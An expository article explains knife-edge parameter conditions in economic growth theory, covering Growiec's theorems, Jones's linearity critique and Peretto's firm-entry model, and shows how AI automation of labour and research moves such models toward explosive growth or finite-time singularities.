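# Knife-edge assumptions in growth models and forecasts of AI-driven explosive growth

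## Why steady growth needs an exact parameter value

Growth theorists are economists who try to explain why output per person rises over decades and centuries, and how fast. They have mostly focused on the fairly steady growth of US income per person, which *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) puts at around 2% a year for the past 150 years. Economists call growth at a constant percentage rate exponential, balanced or steady growth.

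A mathematical model produces steady growth only if some parameter exactly equals a particular number. If the value is slightly off in one direction, growth fades away, and if it is slightly off in the other, growth runs off to infinity. Economists call such a requirement a knife-edge condition. Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, formally defines it as one where the set of parameter values that meet the condition has an empty interior, meaning that every value that meets it has values arbitrarily close by that do not. "φ equals 1" is a knife-edge condition, but "φ is less than 1" is not, since a number such as 0.5 can move a little either way and still qualify. Growiec also proved that every model of exponential growth requires a knife-edge condition.

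Forecasts about artificial intelligence have given the subject practical interest. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) conclude that AI able to replace human labour across most tasks could plausibly push the growth of world output above 30% a year, the threshold Tom Davidson used for "explosive growth" in a 2021 report. Such forecasts use the same growth models with different parameter values.

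### One equation and its three cases

A single equation contains most of the difficulty:

dX/dt = αX^φ

X is the stock of whatever drives growth in a given model, such as machines, skills or knowledge. The left side is the amount the economy adds to that stock per year. The positive constant α sets the overall pace, and the exponent φ (phi) determines how the yearly addition changes as the stock grows. Dividing both sides by X gives the growth rate, αX^(φ−1), from which the three cases follow.

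If φ is exactly 1, X drops out of the growth rate, which stays at α for ever. The solution is X(t) = X₀e^(αt), where X₀ is the stock at the start. For any other φ, separating the variables and integrating gives

X(t)^(1−φ) = X₀^(1−φ) + (1 − φ)αt

When φ is below 1, the right side increases linearly with time, so X grows as a power of time. X never stops growing, but its growth rate falls towards zero. When φ is above 1, the factor (1 − φ) is negative, so the right side decreases linearly and reaches zero at the date X₀^(1−φ)/((φ − 1)α). A negative power of X can reach zero only if X is infinite, so the model has a finite-time singularity at that date. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the model must fail before then.

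Take α = 0.02 and a starting stock of 1, so that growth begins at 2% a year whatever the exponent.

| | φ = 0.9 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X after 100 years | 6.2 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| Growth rate at year 100 | 1.7% | 2% | 2.5% |
| X after 400 years | about 360 | about 3,000 | about 9.8 million |
| Growth rate at year 400 | 1.1% | 2% | 10% |

After a century the three economies still look similar, because a small departure of φ from 1 has little effect that early, even though it determines the distant future. With φ = 1.1, growth reaches 30% a year only after about 467 years, and the singularity arrives after 500. With φ = 1.01, the singularity arrives after 5,000 years, and growth after the first century is 2.04%, which is statistically indistinguishable from 2%.

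This makes it hard to settle the value of φ from the historical record. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, reports US growth of 1.75% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 1.95% from 1950 to 1994. In the later period, the rate fell from 2.20% in the 1950s and 1960s to 1.74% after 1970, a change almost as large as the one that an exponent of 1.1 produces in a century. Growiec concludes more generally that no real-world data will ever statistically reject a sufficiently small deviation from φ = 1. Data also can't show that φ is exactly 1, so any reason to believe in the exact value has to come from somewhere other than growth statistics.

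### Where the standard models put it

In Robert Solow's 1956 model, people save part of output and turn it into capital (machines and buildings). Capital has diminishing returns, which means each additional machine adds less than the one before. The equation for capital therefore has an exponent below 1, and growth in output per person falls toward zero. Solow restored growth by assuming that technology, A, improves at a constant rate g, or dA/dt = gA, which is the equation above with φ equal to 1. The model doesn't explain why technology would improve at a constant rate.

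The AK model, which Marvin Frankel proposed in 1962 and Sergio Rebelo revived in 1991, produces growth without outside technological progress. Its production function is Y = AK, where A is a constant, so output is strictly proportional to capital. If people invest a fixed share of output, the capital stock grows by a fixed percentage. In this model φ is the exponent on capital, and it is assumed to be 1. Without spillovers between firms, φ would equal capital's share of national income, which Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, puts at about one third for physical capital. Spillovers would have to raise it to exactly 1. Solow remarked in 1994 that only a believer in the tooth fairy could count on such a coincidence.

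Paul Romer's 1990 model, part of the work for which Romer received a Nobel Prize in 2018, locates growth in ideas. An idea is nonrival: any number of people can use it at once. To double the output of a car factory, a firm needs a second building, a second set of machines and a second workforce, but it can use the old blueprints again. Doubling the ideas as well would more than double output, so an economy with ideas in it has increasing returns to scale. In simplified form, Romer's equation for new ideas is

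dA/dt = δL·A

where A is now the stock of ideas, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. Each researcher finds new ideas in exact proportion to the ideas already there. A fixed number of researchers therefore produces a fixed percentage growth rate for ever, and a subsidy that permanently enlarges the research workforce permanently raises growth. Romer was open about what made this work. "Linearity in A is what makes unbounded growth possible", runs the sentence that Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) quote in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*.

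In Romer's equation, the growth rate is δL, so it should rise whenever the number of researchers rises. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, tested this prediction against the history of industrial countries and found that growth had not risen with the number of researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in the working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that US research effort had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, about 4.3% a year, while productivity growth had stayed flat or declined.

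### Jones's linearity critique

The evidence on researchers counts against Romer's model in particular, but Jones's other objection, which concerns the form of the equation, applies much more widely. Jones argues in the 2004 chapter that every model that yields steady growth contains a differential equation of the form dX/dt = (something) × X. Growth models differ mainly in which variable they call X and what they put in place of "something". If the exponent on X is not 1, long-run growth disappears or explodes, and modelers have seldom given a reason why it should be 1. Economists had already raised this point, known as the linearity critique, in the 1960s, and it is one reason why early models with built-in growth, such as Frankel's, found few followers.

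Some economists took the critique as a reason to return to the Solow model. Jones disagrees, because that model has the same defect, and its linear equation has no justification at all. Jones still thinks models should produce steady growth, since they have to match more than a century of it. He advises asking why each model's linear equation should hold, and offers a test: if the stock doubled while everyone's behaviour stayed the same, would the yearly addition to the stock double too?

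The exponent on capital is not exactly 1 unless spillovers are just the right size. For human skills, the X of Robert Lucas's 1988 model, the exponent is 1 only if ten hours of study teach a highly skilled person twice as much as someone with half the skill. Jones finds that far from obvious, and thinks a natural starting assumption is that ten hours add about the same in both cases. For ideas, one can argue for a higher or lower exponent, because old discoveries help researchers make new ones but also use up the easy finds. Neither argument implies an exponent of exactly 1. Jones thinks population is the best candidate for an exponent of 1, though other economists disagree.

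In the late 1990s several economists tried to reconcile Romer's result with the evidence on researchers by assuming that a larger population creates more product lines, which keeps the number of researchers per line, and therefore the growth rate, constant. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, showed that this requires a second exact value, because the number of product lines must rise in strict proportion to population. If it rises more slowly, each line gains researchers and growth speeds up again. If it rises faster, research per line falls until growth depends on population growth alone. The original exponent must also still equal 1 within each line, and Bloom and colleagues found that it did not in the individual lines they studied. For example, doubling the density of transistors on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

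Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) give a more technical reply in *Endogenous Growth*. They point out that the exponent need not always be 1, as long as the growth rate of knowledge, for a given number of researchers, approaches a positive constant as the stock of knowledge becomes very large. In their example, existing knowledge and researchers can substitute for each other in producing ideas. If the elasticity of substitution between them (a measure of how easily one replaces the other) is above 1, growth continues without any increase in researchers. If it is below 1, growth continues only if the number of researchers increases. The reply is correct, and it enlarges the family of models with lasting growth. But Jones had already allowed that linearity is only a long-run requirement, and the example meets that requirement by assuming that doubling both knowledge and researchers exactly doubles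 the flow of new ideas.

### Growth with any exponent below 1

Jones's own model keeps Romer's account of ideas and drops the exact exponent:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^φ, with φ below 1

The new parameter λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many new ideas. If some of them make the same discoveries as their colleagues, λ is below 1. At 0.75, doubling the researchers multiplies the flow of ideas by about 1.7.

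To find the long-run growth rate, divide by A:

growth rate of A = δL^λ / A^(1−φ)

The growth rate can be constant only if the top and the bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. Let the number of researchers grow at a rate n. The top then grows at λn, and the bottom grows at (1 − φ) times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives

long-run growth rate of A = λn/(1 − φ)

The economy also converges to this rate on its own. If ideas are growing faster than this, the denominator of the fraction grows faster than the numerator, so growth slows. If they are growing more slowly, growth picks up.

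With a fixed number of researchers, Jones's equation is dX/dt = αX^φ with φ below 1, and growth fades as it did in the numerical example. A growing research workforce sustains growth by continually raising α, which offsets the drag from the low exponent. Economists call the theory semi-endogenous because research inside the model produces the growth, but the long-run rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. A research subsidy raises incomes but does not change the long-run growth rate. Economists still use this approach. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), for example, combines it with a Solow-type economy and again finds that lasting growth depends on population growth and on the exponents in the equation for ideas.

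Economists often replace φ with β (beta), where β = 1 − φ. The growth rate of A is then δL^λ A^(−β), and β measures how strongly past discoveries make further growth harder. Romer's model is the case β = 0. With λ at 1, each doubling of A multiplies the research needed for the same percentage growth by 2^β. For computer chips, Bloom and colleagues estimate β at only 0.2, so each doubling of chip density raised the necessary effort by about 15%. Over some twenty doublings, this compounds to the eighteenfold increase in effort they observed.

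The estimate for the whole US economy is far higher. It was 3.4 in the 2017 working paper. The published version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), lowered it to 3.1 for 1930 to 2015, with λ set to 1, as MacAskill and Moorhouse report in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). At that value, doubling productivity multiplies the research needed to maintain the same growth rate by more than eight. The original exponent, φ, is then −2.1, which means that past discoveries reduce even the absolute amount each researcher adds to productivity.

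Putting β = 3.1 and λ = 1 into the formula, a research workforce that grows 4% a year gives long-run growth of about 1.3%. If it grows 1% a year, the result is about 0.3%. The first figure is close to the pace of research effort since the 1930s. The second is nearer to what a research workforce can manage once it grows only with population. Jones's 2021 paper attributes only about a fifth of US growth since 1950 to population growth and most of the rest to more schooling, a better allocation of talent and a rising share of people in research, none of which can go on increasing indefinitely. (If machines can do the research, n need not follow human births at all.)

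Setting λ to 0.75 lowers the estimate of β from 3.1 to 2.4, but the growth formula uses only the ratio λ/β, which barely moves, from 0.32 to 0.31. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) criticises the method, which infers β from approximate growth rates between two dates, as prone to error, though it finds the results good in the cases where Bloom and colleagues applied it. Fort and colleagues question a more basic assumption, that productivity growth measures the output of ideas. When they counted patents instead, for all US firms, they found that patents per dollar of research had risen between 1977 and 2017 and that the link between a firm's patents and its growth had not weakened. Growth from other sources had declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* attributes this decline to markets in which the more productive firms no longer gain ground on the less productive ones.

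This does not show that β is zero, because patents are only some of the ideas in an economy. But it does suggest that the figure of 3.1 reflects other obstacles as well as the difficulty of discovery, and those obstacles need not grow in step with the stock of knowledge. A forecast that uses the same figure for decades ahead assumes that they will grow in step with it.

Jones's model, however, gives steady growth for any β above zero, that is, any φ below 1, and a small change in φ has a small effect. With 4% more researchers a year, moving φ from −2.1 to −2.0 raises long-run growth from 1.29% to 1.33%. In the equation with constant α, a shift of the same size away from 1 led to either fading growth or a singularity, depending on its direction. Jones's model still has a boundary at φ = 1. As φ approaches 1 from below, the long-run growth rate rises without limit, and at 1 a growing research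 workforce makes growth accelerate for ever. The derivation also assumes that n is constant, and economists disagree about whether that assumption itself requires an exact parameter value.

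## What Growiec proved, and whether any growth model escapes it

Growiec proved that every model of steady growth requires a knife-edge condition. This includes Jones's model, where the condition is that the number of researchers grows at a constant rate. The proof first appeared in *Beyond the Linearity Critique* (2005), and the journal version came out in 2007.

### The proof

Take a model with several stocks, such as ideas and researchers, and collect them in a list X. The size of the stocks determines how fast each of them grows, so the growth rates are a function F(X). On a steady growth path the stocks change but their growth rates do not. By the chain rule,

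DF(X) · dX/dt = 0

DF is a matrix of derivatives that records how much each growth rate responds to a small increase in each stock. The list dX/dt contains the yearly additions to the stocks, and it is not zero in a growing economy. A matrix that turns a nonzero list into zeros is called singular, and adding almost any tiny number to its diagonal entries makes it non-singular. This corresponds to letting each stock's growth rate depend very slightly on the stock's own size. Every model with steady growth therefore has models without it arbitrarily close by, which is the definition of a knife-edge condition.

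If a model has a single stock X that follows dX/dt = αX^φ, its growth rate is αX^(φ−1), and DF is the derivative of that rate, α(φ−1)X^(φ−2). Since α and X are positive, DF is zero only if φ equals 1.

Jones's model has two stocks, ideas (A) and researchers (L). The first row of DF shows how the growth rate of ideas, δL^λ A^(φ−1), responds to each stock. The second row shows how the growth rate of researchers responds, and it consists of zeros because that rate is a constant, n. A matrix with a row of zeros is singular whatever φ and λ are, so Jones can leave both free. Multiplying out the first row gives λn = (1 − φ) × the growth rate of A, the same formula for long-run growth as before. If the number of researchers instead grows at the rate nL^η, a slightly negative η makes growth in researchers fade, and growth in ideas with it, while a slightly positive η makes both stocks infinite in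 finite time. Steady growth therefore still requires an exact value, η = 0, but Jones has moved it from the equation for ideas to the equation for researchers.

Growiec concluded that steady growth is fragile, because the smallest change in a critical parameter destroys it, but that economists can't use this defect to choose between models of steady growth, since all of them have it. Temple (2003), in *The Long-Run Implications of Growth Theories*, had already argued that economists pay too much attention to knife-edge assumptions because they put too much weight on what happens in the very long run.

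Growiec's second conclusion refutes the popular argument that Jones's model is better than Romer's because only Romer's needs an exact value. It does not affect the evidence on researcher numbers. One can still ask which equation is the most believable place for an exact value, or object to a model that needs two of them.

### Giving up on exponential growth

Growiec showed in the 2010 paper that any sufficiently smooth growth pattern a modeller fixes in advance requires a knife-edge condition, not just exponential growth. Examples include logistic growth, the S-shaped curve that biologists use for animal populations, and growth that is slower than exponential.

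Growiec writes the desired pattern as an equation, such as "the growth rate does not change", and takes a path that satisfies both this equation and the model's equations. If he then adds a tiny constant to one of the model's equations, the path no longer satisfies that equation.

Loosening the growth pattern replaces one exact requirement with another. Exponential growth requires a constant growth rate. A looser pattern allows the growth rate to fall, but how fast it falls must depend on its level in a fixed way. A still looser pattern allows that relationship to vary, but only according to a further rule. Each step adds one free parameter, while the space of possible models has infinitely many dimensions, so no series of such steps can cover it.

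Another theorem in the paper shows that a small change to a model can turn unbounded growth into an explosion or a plateau. It applies to any model in which some stock X grows without limit but stays finite at every date. Adding a term cX² to the equation for X's growth makes X infinite in finite time if c is positive, however small, and keeps X below a ceiling forever if c is negative. Steady growth is not special in this respect, because the theorem covers every kind of unbounded growth that stays finite at each date.

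### What counts as a small change

These results use two definitions of a small change. In the argument about patterns, a change is small if it alters the model's equations only a little at every size of the stock. The term cX² has a small coefficient, but it becomes very large when X does. The table shows what each kind of change does to an economy that starts with a stock of 1.

| Equation for dX/dt | Growth rate at the start | Growth rate after 100 years | Long run |
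|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02X | 2% | 2% | 2% for ever |
| 0.02X + 0.01 | 3% | 2.09% | Growth rate approaches 2% |
| 0.02X + 0.00002X² | 2.002% | 2.015% | X is infinite after about 345 years |
| 0.02X − 0.00002X² | 1.998% | 1.985% | X levels off at 1,000 |

The added constant in the second row raises initial growth by half. Growth is then no longer exactly exponential, but the constant's share in growth shrinks as the stock expands, and the long-run rate is still 2%. The same is true of any added term that stays within a fixed bound, provided the starting stock is large enough for growth to continue. Only a term that grows at least as fast as the stock can change the long-run rate of exponential growth. The mathematics gives no reason to expect such a term in a real economy, so whether one exists is an empirical question.

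A small change to the logistic equation likewise means growth no longer follows the exact S-curve, but it still levels off, at a slightly different ceiling. Growiec's theorem on plateaus and explosions therefore excludes models that settle down.

In *On knife-edge conditions with unbounded growth*, Bugajewski and Maćkowiak (2015) judge the earlier results "unclear and not correct" and rebuild the theory for systems with fixed starting conditions. Their main result is that a knife-edge condition is present whenever the desired pattern requires or implies that some variable grows without bound. This includes steady growth and slower growth that never levels off, but not logistic growth, so the result is narrower than Growiec's claim about every pattern.

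One weakness of the 2010 proof is that it shows only that a particular path no longer fits the altered model, when another path of the same type might. For example, suppose a stock grows by the same amount c every year. Adding a small constant to that equation changes c slightly, but the stock still grows by the same amount every year. The conclusion holds in this case, because making the yearly addition depend slightly on the stock would break the pattern, but the proof's argument for it fails. The simpler 2007 argument, applied to a single stock, doesn't have this problem.

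### Proposed exceptions

Jones defends the semi-endogenous model by arguing that its exact assumption is a natural one. In 2003 Jones wrote that it was a biological fact of nature that people "reproduce in proportion to their number". Robert Solow replied in the same volume that birth rates probably depend on population size, that fertility in rich societies is a social phenomenon, and that environmental and social limits tend to produce logistic curves. Growiec sides with Solow and asks whether people are really so different from other animals.

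Jones is right about proportion to the extent that twice as many people with the same habits will have twice as many children. But constant population growth also requires the habits to stay the same, and they have not. Dalgaard and Kreiner cite a 1998 United Nations projection that the G7 countries' population would be about the same in 2050, even with immigration. A linear equation for population is therefore easier to defend than a constant population growth rate, n, which Jones's growth formula needs.

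*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* illustrates how much depends on this assumption. Its model takes population growth as given and, whenever its feasibility conditions hold, has a unique steady growth path as long as a certain combination of its exponents is not zero, which is true for nearly any values. If the combination is exactly zero, a steady path exists only if population is constant or the exponents satisfy a second exact condition. Steady growth looks robust within the model because the exact assumption about population growth is built in from the start.

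Dalgaard and Kreiner try to defend growth without a rising population, requiring only that the growth rate of knowledge approach a positive constant. They ask why a new piece of information should be completely unproductive in finding further ideas merely because many others already exist. That is a good reason to doubt that growth must fade, but it doesn't explain why growth should settle at a constant rate instead of speeding up, a possibility they set aside at the start. They suggest, only as a possibility, a mechanism based on work by Martin Weitzman in which new ideas come from combining old ones. The number of ideas could then multiply ever faster until people's limited capacity to process them holds growth to a constant rate. Without some such mechanism, requiring the growth rate to approach a constant is a knife-edge condition that applies at infinity.

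*Robust endogenous growth* (Peretto, 2018) makes a more ambitious attempt. In its model, production is more than proportional to the knowledge that drives growth. This would normally make growth accelerate, but growth is steady for what Peretto calls a "thick set" of parameter values. A 2016 version made the stronger claim that models of this kind do not require knife-edge conditions.

The model achieves this through the entry of new firms. Massari and Peretto (2026), in *Super-robust endogenous growth*, explain the mechanism for increasing, constant and decreasing returns. Firms improve their products through their own research. If the economy as a whole has increasing returns to the knowledge they build up, profits rise more than proportionally as that knowledge grows. The profits attract new firms with new products, and each existing firm loses market share. This loss offsets the increasing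 returns, so an individual firm's return to innovation stays constant in the long run, and so does growth. If returns are decreasing, entry responds the other way.

Peretto's result and Growiec's theorem are compatible because they concern different sets of changes. Peretto varies the parameters already in his model, while Growiec allows any small change to the equations, including one that would leave a small part of the increasing returns unabsorbed. If that part persisted at every size of the economy, growth would again accelerate. Peretto's model still has an advantage over Romer's, because firms' decisions bring about the exact value that Romer assumes.

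But steady growth in Peretto's model depends on new products entering the market. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a post by the economist Philip Trammell, credits Tom Davidson with pointing out that if the range of products is fixed, then under most parameter values nothing absorbs the increasing returns, and a constant research effort can make growth accelerate. An economy in this model could apparently speed up growth without limit by improving existing products and no longer inventing new kinds. That is hard to believe, and it suggests that the model produces steady growth by the wrong mechanism.

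Massari and Peretto offer some evidence on the other side. With increasing returns, their model implies that an economy far from its steady growth rate returns to it more slowly than one nearby. They estimated the model's equation for this on data from many countries since the Industrial Revolution and found increasing returns. But the model assumes that firm entry fully offsets these returns, so the estimate only measures how much entry has to offset.

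Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, instead drop the requirement that the growth rate be constant. They propose a broader family of "regular" growth paths, on which the growth rate falls at a percentage rate proportional to its own level. These are the paths of dX/dt = αX^φ with φ at or below 1, and the factor of proportionality is β = 1 − φ. They range from exponential growth (β = 0), through growth by the same amount each year (β = 1), towards stagnation as β goes to infinity.

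Groth and colleagues argue that a growth rate can fall to zero without stagnation, although the economist Alwyn Young had written that development in such a case "grinds to a halt". The curves fit the record of rich countries after the Second World War well. Groth and colleagues estimate a β of 0.17 and initial growth of 2.3% a year for Britain in 1951, and a β of 1.43 and initial growth of 12.4% for Germany. On those figures, growth fifty years later would be about 1.9% in Britain and 1.3% in Germany. They do not conclude that growth is fading, since the same data could reflect economies approaching a steady growth rate.

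Growiec replies that this model still has a knife-edge condition, because the equation itself must have exactly the right form even though a whole range of β will do. For example, when β is 1, the economy might add 2% of its original stock every year. If it also loses 0.1% of the existing stock annually, because machines wear out or people forget what they knew, the stock stops growing at twenty times its original level. Groth and colleagues accept that a model with fewer knife-edge conditions is still not free of them.

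Their first example contains another knife-edge assumption, a discount rate of exactly zero. A planner divides a constant population between research and manufacturing, with φ below 1. If the planner gives future generations the same weight as the present one, growth can continue forever. If the planner discounts the future at any constant positive rate, research eventually stops and consumption levels off. Frank Ramsey defended a zero rate on ethical grounds in 1928, which makes this assumption better justified than the exact values in most growth models.

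### An exact value need not be an unlikely one

None of these models is an exception to the theorem, but that matters less than it may seem, because a condition can have an empty interior without being improbable. For example, the set of irrational numbers between 0 and 1 has an empty interior, because every irrational number has rational ones arbitrarily close to it, yet a number drawn at random from that range is almost certain to be irrational. By contrast, a single exact value such as φ = 1 would have zero probability if φ could be anything and nothing favoured 1. The argument therefore depends on whether something favours that value.

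Sometimes there is an economic reason for a knife-edge condition to hold. Hirofumi Uzawa showed in 1961 that in the standard model with capital and labour, steady growth requires technology to act exactly as if it multiplied the number of workers and not the number of machines, unless the production function takes one special form. For decades economists simply assumed that technology acted this way. In the 2000s Daron Acemoglu and Jones each found economic reasons why it might do so on its own. Growiec objects, correctly, that these explanations do not remove the knife-edge condition. But they do make it less surprising that an economy would meet it, as the entry of new firms does in Peretto's model.

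Growiec ends the 2010 paper with three possible readings and does not choose between them. The first, following Temple, is that economists should study limited periods and treat steady growth as a convenience, since restrictive assumptions "allow us to abstract from matters not directly relevant". The second is that knife-edge conditions are unavoidable and economists should compare models by other means, for example by whether one is a special case of another. Growiec suggests statistical tests for models that are not related in that way. The third and harshest is that any model designed to reproduce a pattern in national statistics is flawed from the start, and economists should instead build up from data on individual households and firms.

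Growiec's comments suggest that the choice depends on when a disturbance would become visible. The theorems don't show whether that would be "in 5 or in 555 years", and the model is probably flawed in the first case but probably not in the second. Growiec also thinks that knife-edge conditions remain useful for finding a model's source of growth and the changes that most threaten it, even if they can't be used to choose between rival models. The paper leaves open whether such disturbances have ever occurred. For a forecast covering a few decades, the size of the disturbance is what matters, and a theorem about arbitrarily small disturbances doesn't provide it.

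## How AI automation moves growth models past the threshold

Machines that could do most human work would be a large change to a growth model, not an arbitrarily small one. They would turn labour into an accumulable input, one whose stock rises with output, and in many models this makes growth accelerate. Davidson (2021) set out the case in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Growiec was among those who reviewed a draft.

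### From a growing population to AI workers

Davidson starts by looking for a model that gives a good reason to expect 2% growth throughout this century, and finds none convincing. Most candidates are open to the linearity critique, and Davidson cites Growiec's 2007 proof as a sign that steady growth is hard to explain in general. Davidson allows that some mechanism might hold a parameter at the exact value that steady growth requires. Peretto's model made Davidson slightly more inclined to expect steady growth, although it implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population, while many real markets have become more concentrated.

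The growth of the past 150 years may therefore be a passing phase, perhaps a transition from the accelerating growth of earlier millennia to a future slowdown. Davidson assigns a probability of about 75% to the semi-endogenous explanation, in which a growing population ultimately sustained growth. The United Nations projects that population growth will slow sharply this century, so this explanation predicts slower growth in income per person.

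The case for an explosion comes from a feedback loop, not from anything discussed so far. Growiec's theorem removes a reason to expect 2% growth for ever, but growth can leave a knife-edge by speeding up or slowing down, and Davidson thinks a slowdown is more likely without advanced AI.

In the data Davidson uses, growth in world output first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. One explanation is that more ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. From about 1880 richer families in industrial countries had fewer children, which broke the loop, and growth stopped accelerating. Davidson cites Michael Kremer's finding that five regions long isolated from each other ranked in technology by 1500 in exactly the order of their populations in 10,000 BCE. The evidence is mixed. A model of this loop by David Roodman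 fits the long record well but does not predict how fast growth rose around the Industrial Revolution, and most papers on the period attribute that rise to a one-off structural change.

Roodman's model gives a median date of 2043 for the first year of world growth above 30%. Davidson does not rely on that date, because the model assumes population still rises with output. AI workers could make that assumption true again, since a richer economy could build more of them, much as a richer economy once fed more people.

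Davidson estimates a more than 30% chance of sufficiently advanced AI by 2100, and a more than one-third chance that it would then push growth above 30% a year. Multiplying the two gives a more than 10% chance of explosive growth this century, which Davidson calls "plausible but far from certain".

### The loop in the equation for ideas

With β in place of φ, Jones's equation for new ideas is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

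Suppose AI systems do all the research, and let A be the efficiency of their software. The amount of research labour is then computing power, C, times A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent on A has risen by λ, from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β, even though the number of chips is constant. If λ is greater than β, the exponent is above 1 and A reaches infinity in finite time. If λ is smaller, progress still slows down unless C grows.

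The outcome therefore depends on the ratio λ/β, which differs greatly between fields. It is about 0.32 for the whole US economy and about 5 for computer chips. For software, the review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, revised September 2025) cites an estimate by Daniel Eth and Davidson that is slightly above 1, because the computing power needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year while the number of AI researchers has grown at a slightly slower rate.

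All these figures come from research by humans, and Trammell and Korinek give reasons why AI might do better. An AI lab can build one larger system, while a human lab has to hire more people, and this difference could raise λ. An AI lab can also copy its best researcher. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that the average ability of researchers fell as research employed a larger share of the population. After allowing for this, they estimate an economy-wide ratio of about 0.6. But if research also needs information that only real economic activity generates, more computing power will not be enough.

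At the economy-wide ratio of about one third, automating research does not by itself cause an explosion. Trammell and Korinek find that if workers are still essential in production, automating research raises long-run growth only from one third to one half of the population growth rate. Growth could still surge for a long time before settling at that rate. They calculate that, with software as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months.

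### When machines can also produce

Automating production has a more predictable effect. If machines can do all the work, twice as many machines can make twice as much, because a fixed workforce no longer limits output. This gives a reason for the exponent of 1 in the AK model. If technology is constant, growth is steady but may be very fast. If technology improves at a constant percentage rate, the growth rate itself keeps rising, though output stays finite at every date. If machines also do the research, Trammell and Korinek's model has a finite-time singularity whatever the value of β.

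AI automation can move a growth model past the threshold even if machines are imperfect substitutes for workers. An elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 is enough, though most current estimates put it at or below 1. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines can do every job at some cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth building, even if the machines don't get cheaper.

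Erdil and Besiroglu, researchers at the institute Epoch AI, estimate how cheap an AI worker would have to be. They assume constant technology, a labour share of 0.7, and investment that can buy either ordinary capital or AI workers. Output then grows by more than 30% a year if

cost of one AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is the share of output invested. From the price of computing hardware and an estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, they put the cost at about $15,000. An investment rate of 20% would then be enough, which is ordinary for a Western country. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, the cost is $150,000, and the economy would have to invest its entire output. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies and treats depreciation as negligible. At a depreciation rate of about 30% a year, the required investment rate doubles to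 40%.

This is explosive growth in Davidson's sense, but the growth rate is constant. It becomes a singularity only if ideas enter the loop as well. Let output be AK^α, with a fixed workforce and with capital doing the research. In the long run capital grows in step with output, so K is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). The growth rate of A is then proportional to

A^(λ/(1−α) − β)

Growth accelerates to infinity if this exponent is positive, which is the case exactly when α + λ/β is greater than 1. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if λ/β is 0.32, then α, the exponent on capital, has to exceed 0.68. It is now between about 0.3 and 0.4, so machines would need to take over nearly half of what labour contributes to production, as well as all research. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by growth above 30% this century at about even, but caution against confidence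 in that estimate.

### How much automation is enough

That calculation treats all technology alike. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Korinek (2026) separate software, hardware and general technology, and allow AI to do only some of the tasks in each field. Trammell and Korinek cite a 2025 version of this work, *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, as a generalisation of the condition just derived. Growth explodes, here in the sense of a finite-time singularity, if

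fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1

The f terms are the shares of tasks that AI performs in production (fY), software research (fS), hardware research (fH) and all other research (fA). Each field of research has its own β, with λ set to 1. The term 1 − α is labour's share of income.

The condition adds up the further growth in the AI workforce that results from a 1% increase in it. The effective workforce is the number of chips times their quality times the efficiency of the software. If AI does a share fS of software research, 1% more AI labour raises research effort by fS per cent, which eventually raises software efficiency by fS/βS per cent. Hardware quality rises by fH/βH per cent in the same way. Output also rises, and the extra output can buy more chips. Automated production tasks add fY per cent to the number of chips, and better general technology adds fA/((1 − α)βA) per cent.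 If these effects add up to more than 1%, each round of growth in the AI workforce causes a larger one.

The calibration sets βS to 1, βH to 0.2, βA to 3.1 and the labour share to about 0.6. If AI does the same share f of tasks everywhere, the left side of the condition is f × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.54), or about 7.5f.

| Where AI performs tasks | Left side of the condition | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
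| Production and all research | 7.54f | about 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6f | about 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5f | 20% |
| Software research only | f | more than 100% |
| Production only | f | more than 100% |
| Other research only | 0.54f | more than 100% |

The thresholds are low mainly because of hardware, which accounts for 5 of the 7.54. The hardware figure comes from the history of chips, and Trammell and Korinek note that it leaves out any contribution to chip research from progress in other industries. If that contribution were large enough to make the true βH 0.4, the threshold for automation everywhere would rise from 13% to about 20%.

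Fully automating software research alone makes the left side exactly 1, so software improves at a constant percentage rate. If βS is 0.9, automating a little over 90% of software research is enough for an explosion, but if βS is 1.1, even full automation is not enough. The table shows the difference for software whose efficiency is doubling every year when full automation begins, with the stock of chips held constant.

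| βS | Exponent on software efficiency | Gain after 10 years | Doubling time after 10 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | about 135,000-fold | under 4 months | infinite after about 14 years |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | about 1,000-fold | 12 months | steady growth |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | about 190-fold | 20 months | growth rate falls towards zero |

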